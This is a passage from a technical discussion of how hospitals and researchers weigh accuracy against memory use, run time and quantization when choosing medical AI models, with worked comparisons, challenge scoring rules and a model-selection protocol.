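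The Finnish researchers worked entirely offline with 160 GB of VRAM, more than most hospitals have. Two of their 16 models still ran out of memory, and the study has no accuracy figures for them. One was GPT-OSS-20B, whose 20 billion weights should take only 40 GB at 16 bits each. Working memory for the long records presumably took up the rest, so the formula for the weights gives only the minimum memory a model needs.

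Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) faced the same restriction in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*. They tested 11 models on transcripts of interviews with young people, some of whom were at high risk of psychosis, and left out commercial models to keep the transcripts on university servers. The models with the highest F1 scores generally needed much more VRAM. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.81 between F1 and the number of weights, but they don't report one between F1 and memory use.

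| Model | Weights (billions) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 1.000 | 0.048 | 0.780 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 | 0.948 | 0.459 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 0.983 | 0.367 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.934 | 0.580 | 0.856 |

Zhu and colleagues single out Gemma-3n-E4B as practical because it needed 21 GB of VRAM. The weights of Llama-3.3-70B alone take 140 GB at 16 bits. The larger model's F1 score was 0.020 higher, which looks like a small gain for so much extra hardware.

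F1 understates Llama-3.3-70B's lead over Gemma-3n-E4B. About 63% of the 556 test visits involved someone at high risk, so a model that flagged every visit, as Llama-3.2-3B almost does, would have an F1 of 0.77. The published rates imply that Gemma-3n-E4B would find about 5 more of the 349 high-risk visits than Llama-3.3-70B but raise about 25 more false alarms among the other 207. Each false alarm might lead to a specialist assessment of up to two hours. A busy clinic could reasonably decide that the larger model is worth its memory, while a small clinic might not.

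### A table of 48 terabytes

For models that work on tables, the data can need more memory than the model. A gradient-boosted tree model needs one row for each moment at which it might make a prediction, and one column for each feature. Oufattole, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2024), in *MEDS-Tab*, calculate the size of such a table for MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset, which has over 400 million events and about 30,000 features. With four bytes for each cell, this comes to

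400,000,000 × 30,000 × 4 bytes = 48 terabytes

No ordinary server has that much RAM. But nearly all the cells are empty, because each patient has only a small fraction of the possible diagnoses, drugs and tests. Sparse storage keeps only the filled cells and their column numbers. If a typical row had 200 filled cells, and each took four bytes for the value and four for the column number, the table would take 640 GB, which is 75 times smaller but still too large for most machines.

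MEDS-Tab, the software behind the wide-table trees that came first in Pollet and McDermott's comparison, therefore also splits the patients into groups and processes one group at a time. It then discards the rows that a task doesn't use. To predict readmission, for example, it needs only the rows at discharge, perhaps three of a patient's 50. If the remaining rows still don't fit in memory, it can load one group at a time during training, which takes longer.

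Oufattole and colleagues compared MEDS-Tab with two older programs that build such tables, CaTabRa and tsfresh, on a machine with 1,024 GB of RAM. For each event in a patient's history, each program counted how often every code had occurred up to that point. The table shows the results for 100 patients from MIMIC-IV.

| Program | Time | Average RAM | Peak RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab | 5 s | 0.7 GB | 1.2 GB |
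| CaTabRa | 3 min 17 s | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| tsfresh | 5 min 9 s | 217 GB | 660 GB |

A machine with 256 GB of memory could hold tsfresh's average use but not its peak. With 500 patients, neither of the older programs finished within the ten-minute limit, while MEDS-Tab took 16 seconds and 3.5 GB. MEDS-Tab's developers ran the test and chose the task, but the highest peak was more than 500 times the lowest, which leaves little doubt about how the programs rank on memory use. MEDS-Tab's peak also depends on the data. For 100 patients from eICU, another intensive-care dataset, it was 14.8 GB, about 13 times as much as for the Boston patients.

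Sparse storage also helps some models more than others. XGBoost can learn directly from a table with gaps, but logistic regression generally needs a value in every cell, and filling the gaps with averages makes the table dense again. Logistic regression can therefore need far more memory than XGBoost to train on the same wide table. This problem largely disappears when the model makes a prediction for one patient, whose row takes only 120 kilobytes even when dense.

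### Scans with more than a hundred structures

Segmenting a whole-body scan can also take a lot of memory. A segmentation network gives every voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel, a score for each structure it knows, and the software then labels the voxel with the highest-scoring structure. Isensee and colleagues calculate that for a typical whole-body CT of 512 × 512 × 381 voxels and 125 structures, the scores take 46.5 GB at four bytes each. The software also holds a copy of the scores at the resolution the network works in, which brings the total to 76 GB.

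They ran the standard software on four such scans, using a workstation with a 24 GB graphics card and 64 GB of RAM. Each program could use up to 55 GB of the RAM. The table gives the range across the four scans for 117 structures, counting only the prediction step.

| Method | Time | Peak RAM | Peak VRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, TotalSegmentator | 33–95 s | 8.2–21 GB | 9.6–21 GB |
| One network, nnU-Net 2.8.1 | out of RAM on all four | | |
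| One network, MONAI | out of RAM on all four | | |
| One network, streaming | 3.4–11 s | 1.7–3.2 GB | 2.7–3.8 GB |
| One larger network, streaming | 5.3–12 s | 2.1–3.4 GB | 6.1–7.3 GB |

nnU-Net and MONAI are the frameworks that most researchers in this field use. They failed here with the same network that the streaming method ran in under 4 GB of RAM. On a cluster machine with several hundred gigabytes they would probably have finished, and their Dice score would have given no sign of trouble.

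The streaming method saves memory in two ways. It finishes the scan a few slices at a time, which is possible because each slice depends only on nearby parts of the network's output. While it waits for a slice to be complete, it stores 32 numbers per voxel instead of 125 scores. The network calculates the scores from those 32 numbers by multiplying and adding, and the software combines overlapping parts of the scan with a weighted average, so averaging the numbers first and calculating the scores afterwards mathematically gives the same result. When the researchers ran the network at full precision, the two methods disagreed on at most three voxels per scan.

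TotalSegmentator, a widely used tool, had avoided the memory problem by dividing the structures among five networks and choosing labels at a coarser resolution. Choosing labels this way gives organs jagged edges, and on 30 hand-outlined abdominal scans it lowered Dice by 0.5 to 0.9 points (on a scale of 100), depending on the model. The shortage of memory had therefore been lowering accuracy as well as slowing the software down.

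### Memory bought with time

The streaming method saves both memory and time, which is unusual. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a more common trade-off in *UniPro*. UniPro outlines an organ on one slice of a scan, then works outwards, using the finished slices to guide the next. The researchers compared it with a three-dimensional nnU-Net of almost the same size (about 32 million weights) on abdominal CT scans, using the same graphics card.

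| Model | Peak VRAM | Median time per scan | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D nnU-Net | 3.60 GB | 9.3 s | 88.45 |
| UniPro | 1.93 GB | 28.0 s | 88.20 |

UniPro used 46% less memory but took three times as long, partly because it must finish each slice before starting the next. Its Dice score was lower than nnU-Net's on five of seven sets of 3D scans.

For most hospitals this saving makes little difference, because both models fit on a card with 8 GB. It would matter on a machine with only 2 or 3 GB free, such as an old workstation that is also displaying the scan. A percentage saving in memory is hard to judge without knowing which additional machines can run the model as a result, although some segmentation challenges include memory use in their scoring.

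### When a better score comes from a bigger budget

Memory also affects whether a comparison of accuracy is fair. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 versions of segmentation methods on six public datasets, training each on a single 40 GB card. Many of the newer methods had been reported to beat the original 2018 nnU-Net, but most of them did not in this test.

The earlier claims arose partly because developers had compared large new networks with small old ones. To show how much size alone can improve results, the researchers trained versions of nnU-Net for different amounts of memory. The three larger versions share a slightly updated design and differ mainly in how much of a scan they process at once. In the table, VRAM and time are for training, and the other columns give Dice scores.

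| Version | VRAM | Training time | Kidney tumours | Abdominal organs | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.7 GB | 9 h | 86.04 | 88.64 | 91.54 |
| Medium | 9.1 GB | 12 h | 86.79 | 88.77 | 91.99 |
| Large | 22.7 GB | 35 h | 88.17 | 89.41 | 91.69 |
| Extra large | 36.6 GB | 66 h | 88.67 | 89.68 | 91.48 |

On kidney tumours, the extra-large version scored 1.9 points higher than the medium one, though it used no new idea. If a new method had used 37 GB and beaten the original by two points, the gain would therefore have been no evidence for its design. Extra memory brought no gain on heart scans, so its effect depends on the task.

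Later studies have followed part of this advice. Guo and colleagues matched the number of weights when they measured UniPro's memory and time. In the 2026 streaming paper, Isensee and colleagues ran the same network through every pipeline when they compared memory. Their accuracy comparison was less well matched because the networks differed in size. One network with 102 million weights scored 88.73 on TotalSegmentator's 117 structures, against 88.21 for five specialist networks of 31 million weights each. A single network of the specialists' type scored 88.28, so most of the lead came from using a larger network. They acknowledge that they did not enlarge the specialists or train them for longer, and that fully tuned specialists might still be better.

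### Whether compression removes the problem

Developers can shrink a model after training, usually by quantization, which rounds each weight to a number with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 different values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. One objection to comparing models by memory use is that a hospital could compress any model until it fits.

Compression reduces the memory a model needs. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) measured models with 70 to 72 billion weights at 142 to 146 GB in their original 16-bit form and 41 to 43 GB at 4 bits. The compressed models use about 29% of the original memory, rather than the 25% implied by the number of bits, because the program also needs working memory and some data for undoing the rounding. They should fit on a single 48 GB card, though the researchers did not try one.

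Compressing a model may reduce its accuracy only slightly on average. Zhan and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose and biomedical models on eight sets of biomedical texts. Compressed to 4 bits, the models used about 32% of their original memory, and their average score fell by between 0.001 and 0.015, depending on the type of task. They also took 31% to 54% longer to respond.

These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows accuracy from the Finnish study, the triage study, and *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026).

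| Model | Task | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Questions about Finnish records | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Questions about Finnish records | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions about Finnish records | 79.9% | 72.6% |
| Med42-8B | US medical exam questions | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Emergency triage | 68.9% | 43.1% |

The small models tend to lose more performance, probably because they have fewer spare weights to absorb the rounding errors. The triage test is small, but a drop of 26 points is too large to be due to chance.

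Some published losses are less alarming than they look. The largest loss Twagirayezu and Mitra found on exam questions was 19.7%, but that is relative to the model's original score, which fell from 21.3% to 17.1%. The questions had four options, so the model was already scoring below the 25% or so expected from guessing. Twagirayezu and Mitra also found that one model's score on emergency cases fell by 27%, but there were only 19 such cases.

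Using 8 bits is not always safer than using 4. On exam questions, Twagirayezu and Mitra found that no model lost more than 1.9% at 8 bits, but in the Finnish study Llama-3.1-70B fell to 65.1%, far below its 4-bit score. Lazem and Teahan saw two other 70-billion-weight models produce nonsense with a common 8-bit method, and traced the fault to how the software converts numbers during the calculation. The Finnish result may have the same cause. The number of bits is therefore not enough to predict the loss, and a hospital has to test the exact compressed file and software it will use.

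A compressed model can also agree with the original on most cases overall but disagree much more often on one type of decision. Lazem and Teahan had models accept or reject 2,500 findings and answers taken from patients' case reports, and checked whether the compressed model agreed with the original. They used the compressed model's answer only when its confidence was high enough to keep overall disagreement below 5%. Among the findings that one compressed model confidently rejected, the original accepted 17.4%. The researchers then set separate confidence limits for accepting and rejecting, and passed every doubtful case to the original model. These made up between 1.1% and 20.2% of cases, depending on the model.

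With this safeguard, the average cost per decision falls to about a quarter for the best models, but the full model must remain available for doubtful cases. A hospital that can't send data outside therefore still has to own a machine with 146 GB of VRAM, even if it uses the full model for one case in a hundred.

Compression helps most when it lets a hospital run a better model in the same space. *MedPsy* (2026) describes two medical language models small enough for a phone, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The larger one, compressed to about 3 bits per weight, takes 2.0 GB and outperformed the smaller one at 8 bits, which takes 2.1 GB. Below 4 bits, the smaller model lost accuracy about twice as fast as the larger one, and its developers advise against using it for medical purposes at that level of compression.

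Compression can also change which model is best. On the Finnish records at 16 bits, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B were effectively tied at 95.3% and 95.1%. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B led by two points, and its memory use peaked at 20.5 GB, compared with 53.6 GB for Llama-3.1-70B. A hospital with a 24 GB card that picked the top model at 16 bits would have chosen one it couldn't run even at 4 bits, and overlooked Qwen3-30B, which would have fit at 4 bits with almost no loss in performance.

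## Combining the criteria in one evaluation

A hospital that has tested several models on every criterion will often find that none is best on all of them, so it needs a rule for choosing. It can set minimum requirements and choose the best-scoring model among those that meet them, keep only the models on the Pareto frontier, add up weighted scores, or average the models' ranks. Each rule can lead to a different choice from the same results.

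### Four rules applied to the same results

The timings that Pollet and McDermott collected for twelve methods are a good test. The table shows seven of the methods on the eight random tasks in Boston. The hours include data preparation and training but not prediction, and the ranks are out of all twelve.

| Model | AUROC | Hours per task | Rank on AUROC | Rank on time | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
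| MEDS-Tab-large | 0.9535 | 28.1 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned | 0.9529 | 66.0 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR | 0.9449 | 2.02 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| MOTOR, linear probing | 0.9436 | 2.64 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR, no pretraining | 0.9314 | 1.70 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| RETAIN | 0.9267 | 0.09 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| ICU-XGBoost | 0.9111 | 0.003 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

A hospital that uses minimum requirements sets a limit on each criterion, discards every model that breaks one and chooses the highest-scoring model from the rest. It would choose MEDS-Tab-large with no time limit, MEDS-EIC-AR with a limit of three hours per task, RETAIN with a limit of one hour and ICU-XGBoost with a limit of one minute.

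This rule's main fault is that its limits may be arbitrary. A two-hour limit would exclude MEDS-EIC-AR, which exceeds it by 77 seconds. The best remaining model would be the version without pretraining, whose AUROC is 0.0135 lower. The same limit can also lead to different choices at different hospitals. At Northwestern, which has far fewer records, MEDS-Tab-large takes 2.8 hours and is chosen under the three-hour limit.

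Finding the Pareto frontier does not require setting limits. A model is on the frontier unless some other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Five of the twelve entries are on the Boston frontier: MEDS-Tab-large, both versions of MEDS-EIC-AR, RETAIN and ICU-XGBoost. Fine-tuned MOTOR is not, because MEDS-Tab-large is both faster and slightly more accurate. MOTOR with linear probing is off the frontier for the same reason when compared with MEDS-EIC-AR.

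The frontier's main fault is that it seldom leaves a single winner, especially when there are many criteria. If the criteria ranked twelve models in unrelated orders, an average of about three models would be on the frontier with two criteria and about nine with five. A tiny difference on one criterion, which may be noise, can also put a model on the frontier. If fine-tuned MOTOR had scored 0.001 higher, it would have been on the frontier despite taking 38 hours longer than MEDS-Tab-large.

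To use a weighted sum, the hospital turns each criterion into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. With two criteria, this amounts to putting a price on an hour of computing:

score = AUROC − c × hours per task

Here c is the loss in AUROC that the hospital would accept to save one hour. The table shows which model has the highest score for each range of c.

| AUROC given up to save an hour (c) | Model with the highest score |
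|---|---|
| Less than 0.0003 | MEDS-Tab-large |
| 0.0003 to 0.0094 | MEDS-EIC-AR |
| 0.0094 to 0.19 | RETAIN |
| More than 0.19 | ICU-XGBoost |

The main problem with a weighted sum is choosing the weights. Few people could say whether an hour is worth 0.001 or 0.01 of AUROC, yet the choice between MEDS-EIC-AR and RETAIN depends on the answer. A weighted sum can also miss models that might suit some users. MEDS-EIC-AR without pretraining is on the frontier, and a hospital with a strict two-hour limit should choose it, but no value of c gives it the highest score.

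Analysts often avoid deciding how much one criterion is worth relative to another. Instead, they rescale each criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weight the criteria equally. The result then depends on which models are in the comparison. On the Boston figures, MEDS-EIC-AR scores highest, with 0.972 against RETAIN's 0.961. If the analyst leaves out fine-tuned MOTOR, the slowest model and one that nobody should choose, RETAIN scores highest, with 0.960 against MEDS-EIC-AR's 0.952.

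Averaging ranks avoids the problem of combining measures that are on different scales. *TriALS* (2026), which reports a competition on outlining liver tumours, gives this as a reason for averaging ranks across up to eleven measures of accuracy, some of them percentages and others distances. On the Boston results, RETAIN has the best average rank, although five models have a higher AUROC.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between models. On time, ICU-XGBoost is one rank ahead of RETAIN because it takes five minutes less, and MEDS-Tab-large is one rank ahead of fine-tuned MOTOR because it takes 38 hours less. Average ranks also depend on models that nobody should choose. On a frontier with two criteria, the faster of any two models has the lower AUROC, so the order by time is the reverse of the order by AUROC. If the hospital ranked only the five frontier models, all five would have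 an average rank of 3, so RETAIN has the best average rank among the twelve only because of where the other seven fall.

For a hospital, minimum requirements seem the best of the four methods, because many of its limits are real. A 24 GB card cannot hold a model that needs 30 GB, and an alarm may have to score every inpatient within 15 minutes. Researchers don't know their readers' limits, so they are better off publishing the whole table and marking the frontier. Weighted sums and averaged ranks mainly suit competitions, which have to name a winner.

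### Competitions that score time and memory

Researchers in medical imaging often compare methods in challenges, where the organisers test every entry on the same hidden scans. FLARE, a yearly challenge on outlining organs and tumours, has scored speed and memory since it began in 2021.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Organ and Pan-cancer Segmentation in Abdomen CT*, describe the 2023 round. Each team sent in its program packaged with all the software it needed, and the organisers ran the programs one after another on the same desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card. Four of the 41 programs failed. The organisers ranked the other 37 as follows:

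1. For each of 400 test scans, they calculated six measures. Four were accuracy measures: Dice and a score for how closely the boundaries match, each for organs and for tumours. The other two were running time and graphics memory used over time.
2. They ranked the 37 programs on each measure for each scan, which gave every program 2,400 ranks.
3. They averaged each program's ranks.

Accuracy therefore made up two-thirds of the result, and run time and memory use one-third. The organisers also set tolerances of 15 seconds and 4 GB, which they considered acceptable in clinical practice. Models gained no advantage from going below these limits, so the scheme combines averaged ranks with something like minimum requirements.

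The tolerances seem to have affected which programs counted as fast. The winning program took 8.6 seconds per scan on average. The fourth-placed program, described in *Two-Stage Hybrid Supervision Framework* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), took 11.1 seconds, yet Ma and colleagues rate it as the fastest of the top five. This is probably because they compared times after applying the tolerance, so a program gained more from staying under 15 seconds on every scan than from a low average.

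The organisers recorded memory use ten times a second and added it up over the run. FLARE22's *Evaluation Metrics*, the rules for the previous year, counts only the excess over 2 GB, so a program that uses 5 GB scores 30 gigabyte-seconds if it runs for 10 seconds and 60 if it runs for 20. A slow program that exceeds the limit therefore scores worse on memory as well as on time. Under the 2022 rules, a program that hangs receives a Dice score of 0 and a running time of one hour.

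The limits have changed from year to year. The 2025 tolerances were 45 seconds and 4 GB, according to *Lite ENSAM* (2025), which describes an entry for outlining tumours. The organisers measured main memory that year instead of graphics card memory. The plan for 2026, *Fast, Low-resource, Accurate, Robust, and Effectual Medical Image Segmentation and Classification*, has three tasks: outlining many kinds of tumour, building models that configure themselves for new datasets, and interpreting images with models that combine vision and language.

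Other challenges give time and memory more or less weight. *Efficient automatic segmentation for multi-level pulmonary arteries* (2023) describes PARSE, a challenge on outlining the arteries of the lungs. PARSE gave equal weight to Dice, the distance between the predicted and reference outlines, running time and graphics memory, so accuracy counted for half. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (2025) describes an ultrasound challenge in which accuracy counted for 70% and computing resources for 30%. The organisers wanted to discourage ensembles, which run several large models and combine their answers.

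In some challenges, efficiency has little or no effect on the ranking. ToothFairy2 uses run time and memory use only to break ties on accuracy. A challenge on outlining the airways, *Multi-site, Multi-domain Airway Tree Modeling (ATM'22)* (2023), measured both on a named workstation and published the results, but left them out of the ranking.

Other evaluations set minimum requirements. SegRap's *Evaluate and Ranking* allows each program up to 24 GB of graphics memory, 64 GB of main memory and three minutes per case, then scores it on accuracy. HECKTOR 2026's *submission instructions* allow 25 minutes per job on one NVIDIA T4 card with 16 GB. A hospital can see from these limits what hardware is enough, which an average rank doesn't show.

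### Whether accuracy suffered

The results from FLARE suggest that rewarding speed need not push developers towards worse models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report in *Fast and Low-GPU-memory abdomen CT organ segmentation* that the winner of the first round was 19 times faster than the best existing method and used 60% less graphics memory, with comparable accuracy. In 2023, the winner had the highest tumour accuracy of the top five, with an average Dice of 64.9%, and took under nine seconds. Another entry had a very competitive Dice but took 99 seconds per scan, so the extra time gave it no clear advantage.

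This does not prove that the limits have no effect on accuracy, because teams design their programs to fit them. The program in *Knowledge Distillation from Cross Teaching Teachers for Efficient Semi-Supervised Abdominal Organ Segmentation* (2022) peaked at 2,025 MB on every scan, just under that year's tolerance of 2,048 MB. Liu and colleagues used a large network to label extra training scans, but trained a smaller one for the final program to keep it under 4 GB. Nobody entered the same method without limits, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. In the nnU-Net experiments, larger networks improved the outlines of kidney tumours but not those of the heart, so any loss is probably greatest for tumours.

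To check whether the 2023 rankings were stable, Ma and colleagues also bootstrapped the 400 test scans 1,000 times and ranked the programs again each time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The values were close to 1 for every measure, so the order hardly depended on which scans were in the test set. But this check doesn't cover the organisers' own choices. A different tolerance, or equal weight for accuracy and efficiency as in PARSE, could still have changed the winner.

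An average can also hide a specific weakness. In PARSE, one team came first on Dice for the small branch arteries and second for the whole artery tree, but 18th for the main artery, which would matter to a surgeon who cares mostly about the main artery.

### Weights for each clinical use

If no set of weights suits everybody, evaluators can choose them separately for each use. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) do this in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*. Their framework, OpTFM, covers 45 foundation models for tabular data and has 25 measures in six groups: generalisability, privacy, learning from little data, scalability, interpretability and fairness. For each use, they give every measure a weight from 2 to 5, multiply it by the model's score out of 10, and add up the results.

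The combined evaluation was applied to screening for iron deficiency and to predicting outcomes in heart failure. Records of heart-failure patients are larger and more complex, so scalability makes up 15% of the maximum score for heart failure, compared with 11% for iron deficiency. The table shows six of the eight highest-ranked models.

| Model | Iron deficiency (maximum 1,020) | Heart failure (maximum 1,070) |
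|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 966 | 1,014 |
| TabICL | 966 | 1,014 |
| MediTab | 962 | 998 |
| VIME | 958 | 1,004 |
| SAINT | 948 | 980 |
| XTab | 937 | 983 |

The same two models tie for first place in both uses, but the order below them changes. VIME overtakes MediTab, and SAINT, which is slow to train, falls from sixth to last of the eight. The researchers gave fairness more weight for heart failure, but this did not affect the order because all eight models have the same fairness score.

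The scores are a bigger problem than the weights, because the researchers did not measure them. Each model starts with 10 on every measure and loses a point for each relevant property it lacks, such as a way of handling missing data. The researchers first took these properties from each model's own paper, and later from independent studies where these existed. This change moved TabPFN v2 from first place in both uses to 12th and 17th, a much larger shift than changing the weights caused among the top eight. None of the six groups of measures includes plain accuracy on the task. A hospital could use the list of 25 measures as a reminder of what to check, but it should replace the scores with its own measurements.

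Cost is a more natural way to combine criteria, because it already covers the machines and the time they run. MedHELM, a 2025 Stanford benchmark for language models on medical tasks, measured the performance of nine models and estimated the cost of running each. DeepSeek R1 did best, winning 66% of head-to-head comparisons, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had comparable results at about 40% lower estimated cost. Newer models have replaced both, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. Cost works best as a measure for a hospital that pays a cloud provider for each answer. It does not show whether a model fits in the memory of the hospital's own graphics card, or whether an answer arrives in time.

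### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two guidelines influence what developers of prediction models publish. The TRIPOD+AI checklist (2024) has 27 items, and PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging whether a study is sound and applies to the reader's own patients. The table compares the criteria with the TRIPOD+AI checklist.

| Criterion | What TRIPOD+AI asks for |
|---|---|
| Performance | Estimates with confidence intervals |
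| Generalisability | Differences between the development and evaluation data, and variation between hospitals if the researchers examined it |
| Bias between groups | Performance in key subgroups, and any steps taken to make the model fair |
| Interoperability | How to handle poor or missing inputs in use, what expertise users need, and whether the code is available |
| Run time | No item |
| Memory use | No item |

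PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. They cover the patients and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis, but not run time or memory use. "Bias" in PROBAST+AI mostly means a flaw in the study that distorts its results, not a difference between groups of patients.

These omissions are reasonable for guidelines on whether a study's predictions can be trusted, since a slow model can still be accurate. But a study can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still leave a hospital unable to tell whether the model will run on its computers. Developers could report the hardware, the time per prediction and the peak memory in about two lines.

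### A protocol for choosing a model

A hospital that wants to choose among finished models can proceed in this order:

1. State the use and its limits. Before seeing any results, the team writes down who will act on the output, at what risk threshold and by when. It also lists the machine the model will run on, the groups of patients to check, and how much performance it would give up for a simpler or faster model.
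2. Test installation. The team runs each model on a sample of the hospital's own records, checks the codes and units of the most important inputs one by one, and notes the staff hours this takes. It reports models that fail instead of quietly leaving them out.
3. Validate externally. The team scores the models on recent patients who played no part in building them. It reports the AUROC, a calibration plot and net benefit at the chosen threshold, and leaves out predictions that come too late to be useful.
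4. Report results for each group. The team compares the models within each group, with confidence intervals, and says which groups are too small to judge.
5. Measure time and memory on named hardware. The team uses the machine from step 1, with the longest records and at the busiest hour. It records the slowest prediction and the highest memory use as well as the averages.
6. Compare the scores, with their uncertainty, among the models that remain. The team calculates the difference between each pair of models on the same patients. If the leaders are within the margin from step 1, it chooses on ease of use, speed or cost.

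In step 5, the team must time the same version of the model that it scored in steps 3 and 4. *3D Cross-Pseudo Supervision (3D-CPS)* (2022), for example, processed scans at a different resolution in its final FLARE submission than in its other experiments, because the test machine had a memory limit of 28 GB. The accuracy in those other experiments therefore comes from a different setup from the one that the organisers timed.

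Suppose a hospital with 600 inpatients wants an alarm that scores each patient every 15 minutes on a server with 64 GB of RAM. The alarm must have a sensitivity of at least 70% in every patient group large enough to judge. The table shows invented results for five models.

| Model | Published AUROC | AUROC at the hospital | Lowest sensitivity in any group | Time for 600 patients | Peak RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
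| A | 0.90 | could not run | | | |
| B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 40 min | 20 GB |
| C | 0.87 | 0.83 | 51% | 2 min | 6 GB |
| D | 0.85 | 0.82 | 74% | 3 min | 9 GB |
| E | 0.84 | 0.81 | 76% | 10 s | 1 GB |

Model A fails at installation because its developers did not document the laboratory units. B is too slow, and C misses about half of the sick patients in one group. D and E remain. The hospital can choose E, which had the lowest published score, if it decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.02 in AUROC and the confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin.

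Before it rejects a model, the hospital should ask what it would cost to remove the obstacle. Splitting the patients across three servers could cut B's run time to about 13 minutes, which might be worth the price for an AUROC 0.02 higher than D's. This partly answers the complaint that limits are arbitrary, because the hospital considers what it would cost to meet them. For A, it can ask the developers for the missing units.

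Researchers who compare methods have no single hospital in mind, so they can't set the limits in step 1. They can still do the other steps and publish the results for every model, including those that failed, so that readers can apply their own limits.

### Picking the flattering criterion

More criteria give developers more chances to find one on which their own model looks good. Suppose a new model is no better than eleven others, and five unrelated criteria rank the twelve in random order. The new model has a one in twelve chance, about 8%, of coming first on any given criterion. Its chance of coming first on at least one of the five is

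1 − (11/12)⁵ = 35%

A developer who chose the criterion after seeing the results could claim a win about a third of the time. Choosing weights would give the developer even more freedom, since changing the weight given to an hour of run time could put any of four models first on the Boston results.

Reporting a single score does not remove the danger that developers will choose an evaluation that favours their model. Those who report only AUROC can still choose the task, the dataset and the models they compare against. Some of the claims to have beaten nnU-Net rested on such a choice.

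The best protection is to fix the criteria, limits and weights before anyone sees the results, and then to report all of them. Challenge organisers already do this. Ma and colleagues registered the design of the 2023 FLARE challenge in advance, and it passed peer review before the launch. The teams knew the tolerances while they were building their programs, and the organisers could not change them afterwards to favour a particular entry. A hospital can get much of this benefit by dating the document from step 1 and keeping it with the results.

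### Why not let a trial decide

The other objection is that these criteria don't directly measure what patients care about. A randomised trial could compare patients whose doctors use a model with patients whose doctors don't, and count deaths, complications or days in hospital. Late warnings, crashes and poor predictions for some groups of patients would all affect these outcomes, so nobody would need to weigh the criteria against one another.

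A trial is the right test of whether a model does any good. A model can pass all six steps and still harm patients, as in the example of the surgeons who stop operating on people with a poor prediction. But a trial is a poor way to choose among many models, because the differences between them are small. For an outcome that occurs in a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the number of patients needed in each group is about

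n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To show that a model lowers deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Under the same assumptions, showing that a second model lowers deaths further, from 9% to 8.8%, takes about 318,000 patients in each group. Trials in which whole wards switch to the model together usually need even more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

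The protocol narrows twelve models to one or two that work at the hospital, and the trial tests whether using one of them is better than using none. Between the two, a hospital can run the chosen model silently, so that it makes live predictions that staff don't see, as Wong and colleagues did with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. A silent run needs few resources and reveals late data and slow predictions before they can affect anyone, but it cannot show how doctors will respond to the warnings.
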